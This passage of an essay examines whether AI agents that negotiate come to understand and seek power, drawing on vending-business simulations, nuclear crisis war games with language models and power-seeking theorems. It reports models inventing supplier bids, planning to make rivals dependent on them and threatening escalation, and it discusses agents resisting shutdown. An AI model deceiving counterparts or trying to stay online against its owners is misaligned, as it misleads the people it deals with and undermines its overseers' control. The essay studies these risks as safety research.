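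The plans don't show how much leverage Fable 5 gained. To measure the effect of the false quote, Andon Labs would have to compare the supplier's price with the one it would have offered if Fable 5 had told the truth. Comparing different models is only a rough substitute. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and the testers found no examples of deception. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Two months later, Opus 5 earned its record balance while inventing supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Perhaps the deception raised its earnings, but the models also differ in many other business skills.

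Those other skills can matter more than leverage. In *AutoVend* (2026), language models each managed 20 vending machines in factories, offices and other places, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five models did worse than a simple program with fixed rules for managing stock. Such a program doesn't need a way to make rivals depend on it, and lacking one may not hurt its results much in a business where the main problem is getting the right drinks to the right machine.

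### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, forecast each other's next action, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored each option, up to 1,000 for nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

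The table leaves out the games that models played against copies of themselves:

| Model | Average forecast error, games without a deadline | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 forecast its rivals' actions almost as accurately as Claude did but still lost every game. With so few games, this could partly be bad luck, but it also fits the difference between predicting an action and predicting a response. Each turn, Payne asked the models only to forecast what the rival would do next. A model can do that correctly without being able to predict what the rival would do later if the model threatened it, gave in or did nothing. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, and its rivals learned that they could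 safely push further. To prevent this, it would have needed to foresee how its restraint would affect them.

Claude seems to have managed its influence better. When its announced and actual moves were mild, the two matched 84% of the time, so its rivals had reason to believe it. Once it moved into the nuclear range, its actions mostly went beyond what it had announced. The rivals had a record of this behavior but did not adapt.

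The models' private reasoning contains many statements about leverage, including one model's statement that its rival might read a signal as weakness, "which we can exploit", and Gemini's description of its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. These statements are explicitly about how one's own moves change another actor's beliefs and behavior, so they support the highest grade. But Payne's procedure required the models to reflect on their opponents before every move. The results show that the models can reason this way when prompted, and are weaker evidence that they would do it unprompted.

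GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is better evidence because it appears in the model's actions. The median of its highest escalation scores rose from 175 to 900, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. A new fact such as a deadline can test for reasoning about leverage. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change.

### Misjudged threats

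All three models sometimes misjudged what their threats could achieve. GPT-5.2 predicted that one nuclear signal would show resolve "without triggering immediate response", but Claude escalated at once. In another game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2, which had little left to lose, then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

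Gemini made a similar mistake on the last turn of a game with a deadline. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, "fearing my 95% nuclear superiority". GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and the game's rule for random accidents turned it into full nuclear war. Gemini had assumed its weapons guaranteed influence over a rival that was about to lose anyway. On Harsanyi's account, it had overlooked how much worse off GPT-5.2 would be if it refused to hold back.

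Overall, the models' rivals de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear threats or strikes. To measure leverage by Dahl's definition, one would have to subtract how often the rivals would have de-escalated anyway. The nuclear moves made de-escalation more likely if that baseline was below 25%, and less likely if it was above.

The models also never tested how much leverage concessions would give them. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. A small concession might sometimes have ended a crisis with smaller losses than another threat would have.

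### Customers with leverage over the shop

Some of the clearest failures come from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. Employees talked it into giving them discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 a can next to a refrigerator where employees could get it for free, and did not change its plans when a customer mentioned this.

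Claude's customers had a very good outside option, since they could get the same product free a few steps away, and Claude had been told about it. Claude could presumably have explained why nobody would pay $3 in that situation, but it did not use that knowledge to set its prices. An AI agent at a newspaper's offices did no better. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering items including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

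### What looking inside could add

A model's written reasoning can't establish whether it uses the information it has, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind its actions. An experimenter could first test this without access to the model's internals. Before an AI buyer makes an offer, the experimenter could ask it how likely the supplier is to accept $3.20, $3.60 and $4.00, then randomly vary which of these offers the supplier receives. Comparing the buyer's estimates with how often the supplier accepts each offer would show whether the estimates are accurate. If the experimenter then told the buyer that a case was now worth $8.00 to the retailer, its next offer would show whether it uses those estimates to plan.

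Examining the model's internal states could show whether it forms such forecasts when nobody asks for them. The experimenter would look for a pattern of activity from which the three chances can be recovered, then alter the pattern and see whether the offer changes. Finding the pattern would be enough to show that the model encodes its leverage, but not that it uses this information to make the offer. Altering the pattern matters because, in people, the medial prefrontal cortex carried a signal related to their influence, yet patients with damage there still influenced their opponents just as well.

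## From leverage in one deal to awareness of power in general

An agent that can forecast how a water supplier will respond to each of its offers knows something about one company and one product. According to the fifth step of the argument, such an agent also has strategic awareness, which means it plans with a fairly accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power. For strategic awareness, the agent would also have to understand general-purpose power, the resources and positions that help with many different goals.

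### Scoring a position by the choices it leaves open

Carlsmith suggests we can think of this kind of power in terms of how many options an agent has. Other things being equal, an agent with more options is more likely to find one that serves its goals, whatever they are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quantifies this idea by scoring a position on how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Having money raises the score because it helps with most goals, and being tied up lowers it.

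Suppose the retailer will need water for many years, but its managers haven't decided whether they will care most about price, plastic waste or fast delivery. Each supplier has a random number between 0 and 1 for how well it will serve whichever goal they choose. If a contract ties the retailer permanently to one supplier, it gets a number that averages 1/2. If it can choose between two suppliers, it gets the higher of two numbers, which averages 2/3. (Two random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, so the higher point is on average two thirds of the way along.) A third supplier would raise the average to 3/4.

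The full definition covers rewards that arrive over many rounds:

power of a position = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of (best total reward from there − reward for being there now)

Here γ is how much a reward next year counts compared with the same reward this year. The subtraction removes the reward for the present position, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front turns the total into a yearly figure. If γ is 0.9 and the retailer can never change suppliers, its total reward averages 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, which adds up to 5. Subtracting this year's 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5 again. Turner and colleagues calculated scores for three positions in an abstract example, which correspond to these:

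| What the retailer can do from next year on | Power |
|---|---|
| Buy from its present supplier only | 0.50 |
| Buy from a second supplier, but never two years in a row | 0.59 |
| Choose freely between the two every year | 0.67 |

The scores depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal anyone might have were to buy from the present supplier, the first position would score as high as the other two. Turner and colleagues deal with this by swapping the rewards among the outcomes in every possible way. A position with more options may score lower under some of these swaps, but it scores higher under at least as many.

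Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares what an agent could bring about from each position, without using averages. One position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other does and something else besides. An all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power can come close to expanding the agent's options in every respect. But most real choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others. For example, if only one supplier offers glass bottles and only the other delivers on Sundays, an exclusive contract with either gives up something the other offers. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices if we know nothing about the agent's goals.

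So an agent can understand power well and still be unable to say which of two contracts would give it more. But it doesn't need a complete ranking of its options by power to have strategic awareness.

### A better deal with less power

An agent's leverage can increase while the general-purpose power of the company it works for declines. Suppose the water agent may now include in its offer a promise that the retailer will never buy water from anyone else. With the promise, the supplier's chance of accepting $3.20 rises from 20% to 95%. The expected payoff is 0.95 × $1.80, or $1.71 a case, compared with $0.98 for offering $3.60 without the promise.

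The promise has an effect of 0.75 on the supplier's answer by Dahl's measure, more than any change in price could achieve. It also moves the retailer from the bottom row of the table to the top row, which lowers the retailer's power from 0.67 to 0.50. An agent that predicts only the supplier's answers would miss this loss of power, so it could be excellent at getting suppliers to sign while gradually leaving its employer with no alternatives.

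Leverage concerns one actor's behavior on one matter, while general-purpose power depends on what the agent could do next across many goals, including goals that involve nobody else. For example, a company with a warehouse full of water has more options even if no supplier reacts to the stockpile.

Some measures used in AI research fall between leverage in one deal and power in general. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2024) addresses the risk that one member of a team of AI agents could ruin the results for everyone by failing or turning hostile. Li and Dennis therefore measure one agent's power over another, which makes their measure closer to leverage than Turner and colleagues' score is.

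### Two questions for an AI agent

Carlsmith gives two example questions that a strategically aware planner's models should allow it to answer about as well as a person could:

- What would happen if I had access to more computing power?
- What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off?

Both are about the agent's own position. An AI negotiator may know a lot about how its employer could gain market power and still have no model of the computers it runs on or the people who can shut it down.

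Carlsmith's example of a planner that fails the test is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo chooses its moves by working through its opponent's likely replies. Many good moves in Go are threats that the opponent has to answer, so the player who makes the threat decides where the opponent plays next. AlphaGo therefore has a detailed model of how its moves affect another player, but that model covers only the game. It doesn't represent computing power or people who might turn it off.

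AlphaGo is a counterexample to the fifth step as stated. It satisfies the first four steps within its game as well as any agent could, but the conclusion isn't true of it.

Carlsmith also thought that the self-driving cars of 2021 failed the test, though he had not looked into them closely. As he understood it, they combined route planning like that in online maps with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. A car can move into a gap because it predicts that the driver behind will brake, without modeling what it could do with more computing power.

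The same two questions separate three kinds of software that might deal with the retailer's suppliers and competitors:

| | Price-setting program | Negotiator trained only on contracts | General language model as negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it models | Its own and its rival's last prices | Suppliers' answers to prices and terms | Most subjects people write about |
| Can it answer the question about computing power? | No | No | Yes |
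| Can it answer the question about being turned off? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it plan with the answers? | It has none | It has none | Needs testing |

The price-setting program could be one of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs. Turning the program off would end its profits, but no entry in its table of estimated profits describes that event. If its designers added a move called "buy more memory", the program might learn from experience that the move raises its profits. It would then have an estimate for one more move, but no information about why the move worked or what else memory is good for.

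The contract negotiator comes closer. If its training data included deals with and without competing suppliers, it might correctly predict how much a second supplier would lower the price. That is knowledge about a source of power in one market. Since strategic awareness comes in degrees, one could credit the negotiator with a little, but it would fail both of Carlsmith's questions.

A company that wants a specialized negotiator today may, however, get a general language model with a page of instructions about contracts. Such a model knows about much more than contracts. Carlsmith points out that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. Such text explains what data centers do, how companies gain market power and how people switch off computers. The model can discuss all this even if it has never negotiated with anyone.

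An agent may know what computing power does for it without using that knowledge to plan. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith notes that a language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. Someone could test an agent that negotiates with a supplier for a retailer by offering it, for $50, extra computing time that would improve its forecasts of the supplier's answers. Better forecasts would save the retailer about $500 in one negotiation and about $5 in another. An agent that bought the time only in the first negotiation would be planning with a model of what computing power does for it.

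For the second question, the experimenter could mention that the agent will go offline at five o'clock. The agent might respond harmlessly by making its final offer at half past four, or it might look for a way to stay online, which its owners would not want. Both reactions would show that the agent plans with some understanding of what being turned off means, but only the second is an attempt to keep power.

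### How a model of leverage could spread

AlphaGo shows that the step can fail, but negotiating gives a system more reason to think about power than playing a board game does. A negotiator's leverage over a supplier depends on things outside the conversation, such as its alternatives, money, allies and reputation, and it can improve all of these before it makes an offer.

Suppose the retailer could find and approve a second water supplier for $1,000. The agent expects that the first supplier would then accept $3.20, $3.60 and $4.00 with probabilities of 60%, 85% and 95%. The best offer is still $3.60, but its expected payoff rises from $0.98 to $1.19 a case. On an order of 10,000 cases, the expected payoff rises by $2,100, even if the retailer never buys from the second supplier. An agent that considers what it could do before making the offer therefore has reason to spend the $1,000.

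So far the agent treats the second supplier as useful for one purpose only. If it also buys sugar, rents trucks and negotiates leases, it will find that alternatives, cash and a reputation for paying on time help in each case. It can learn this separately for every market, but learning once that such things usually help takes less experience and also works in markets it has never seen. An agent that doesn't know its next task has even more reason to learn the general lesson, since it would benefit from something like Turner and colleagues' average.

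Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that shows how competition can teach agents to control resources. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with blocks and ramps. The hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The hiders then began locking the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but locking them away left the seekers with fewer options.

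Nobody had rewarded either team for handling the objects, so the objects' usefulness was enough to produce the behavior. In terms of the three grades of modeling, the hiders used leverage. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to credit them with. They may have learned a habit that suited this game without any idea that controlling resources is useful in general.

In the simulated vending business, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it, which is better evidence that an agent can reason about where leverage comes from. But Claude Fable 5 is a general language model and could have drawn on what it had read about monopolies and supply chains, so we can't tell from its plan whether bargaining alone would have taught it the same thing.

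### Why it could stay in one market

Awareness of leverage in one deal may not spread to awareness of power in general. An agent's knowledge may apply only to the people it deals with, since what the water supplier fears may not matter to a landlord. And if a company uses its negotiator only for water deals, the negotiator has no chance to learn which sources of leverage work elsewhere.

The available moves also limit what the agent needs to model. An agent that can only name a price can't approve a second supplier, so it can do its job perfectly without estimating what one would be worth. The company decides which moves to give it. An agent that can send emails, open accounts and hire contractors has many more ways to improve its position than one that fills in a single field on a form, so modeling them is more useful to it.

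An agent may also have knowledge about power but not use it in planning. For example, a language model with extensive knowledge of market power might choose its offers by imitating contracts it has seen. A small change to its instructions might be enough to make it use that knowledge.

These possibilities are a reason to take Carlsmith's warning about human comparisons seriously. People use their broad understanding of the world in every task, so it is easy to assume that the task requires it. Good negotiators usually understand money, status and alliances, but a program might negotiate well without understanding them. Carlsmith writes that one might have expected automated cars to need a broad understanding of what is going on around them, but the cars of 2021 had little. One might also have expected a program that writes complex code to plan at a high level, and he thought it unclear whether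 the language models that wrote such code did.

Specialization also has economic advantages. A factory worker who does one job doesn't need to understand the company's strategy, and Carlsmith expects that highly specialized AI systems may likewise need less planning and strategic awareness.

However, his warning is about what a task requires, and a company may use a model that can do more than that. If adapting a general language model is the cheapest way to get a competent negotiator, the company will get a model that can answer both of Carlsmith's questions, even if a narrower program could have bargained just as well. The fifth step is then a bad inference, but its conclusion is often at least partly true. The agent's knowledge of power comes from how developers train general models, so it would have that knowledge even if its job were to translate recipes. A company can therefore avoid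 much of it by using a system with narrower training, if it accepts whatever that system does less well.

### Knowing about power and seeking it

All five steps are about what an agent's predictions and models contain. The only goal they assume is that the agent wants to do well at its task. So even if every step held, the argument would show only that competent negotiators know about power, not that they want it.

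Several other conditions must hold before such knowledge leads an agent to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. One condition in Carlsmith's 2025 essay is that the agent considers a plan to do so. He describes two ways this condition might not be met. The agent might not consider a plan that it would reject at once if it came to mind. Or it might fail to think of a plan it would have liked, as a sociopath might never notice how easy it would be to rob an elderly neighbor. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second case, because people would then be safe only as long as a highly capable system kept making a mistake.

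His earlier report describes a harmful system that never considers seeking power. An AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns has faulty goals and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one town. It could seek power by breaking into other computers to improve its calculations or by resisting attempts to remove it from the grid, but it might understand both options and still leave them out of its search for plans. Training could produce such a system, because developers will discourage any attempt they see to gain power. But getting a planner to skip exactly the plans that would help it most seems to Carlsmith like "a delicate dance".

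The agent must also care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. A ten-minute negotiation may leave no time to acquire more computing power and benefit from it. Carlsmith thinks many tasks people want AI to do are too short to encourage any large-scale pursuit of power. Managing a company's suppliers for five years could allow enough time.

Finally, seeking power has to look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by breaking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of success and would have to live in hiding afterward. Suppose she values her present life at 50 points, a successful theft at 90 and a failed one at −60, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes off 20 points either way. The attempt is then worth

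0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−60) − 20 = −5

and she stays at her desk. If success were certain, the theft would be worth 70 points and she would do it. She understands what $10 million could do for her in both cases. Her values are the same too, and only the odds have changed.

The mathematical results about power help with only part of this. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes is to keep options open. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so the best policy for most of these rewards also avoids shutdown. But the theorems describe optimal policies, which trained systems rarely learn. More power also doesn't always help an agent achieve its goal. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and one position lets an agent achieve them to degrees of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3, while another gives 0.4 for each. The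 first position gives more power, measured as the average across goals, but an agent with either of the last two goals does better in the second.

Tarsney proves a similar result for agents with randomly chosen goals. Such an agent is more likely than not to prefer one position to another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will even accept a small risk to get it. Real options often can't be ranked this way, so Tarsney thinks the result may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in most situations. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, which the water negotiator doesn't have, however well it understands its suppliers.

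Developers also don't choose goals at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such results show what might happen if designers used no judgment, when we want to know what will happen given their likely choices. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

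In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI agent with several goals could likewise see how useful power would be and still turn it down. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in exchange, which is a much stronger claim.

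Thorstad offers some evidence that language models would not be so single-minded. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model has the relevant moral knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would act during a long task, because an agent can fail to use moral knowledge in planning just as it can fail to use knowledge of power.

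Knowledge of power can also help prevent its concentration. Li and Dennis measure how much power agents have over one another to train teams that avoid concentrating it in one member. A retailer could similarly instruct its negotiator never to make a small supplier depend on the retailer for most of its sales. To follow that instruction, the negotiator would have to recognize when a profitable contract would create that dependence.
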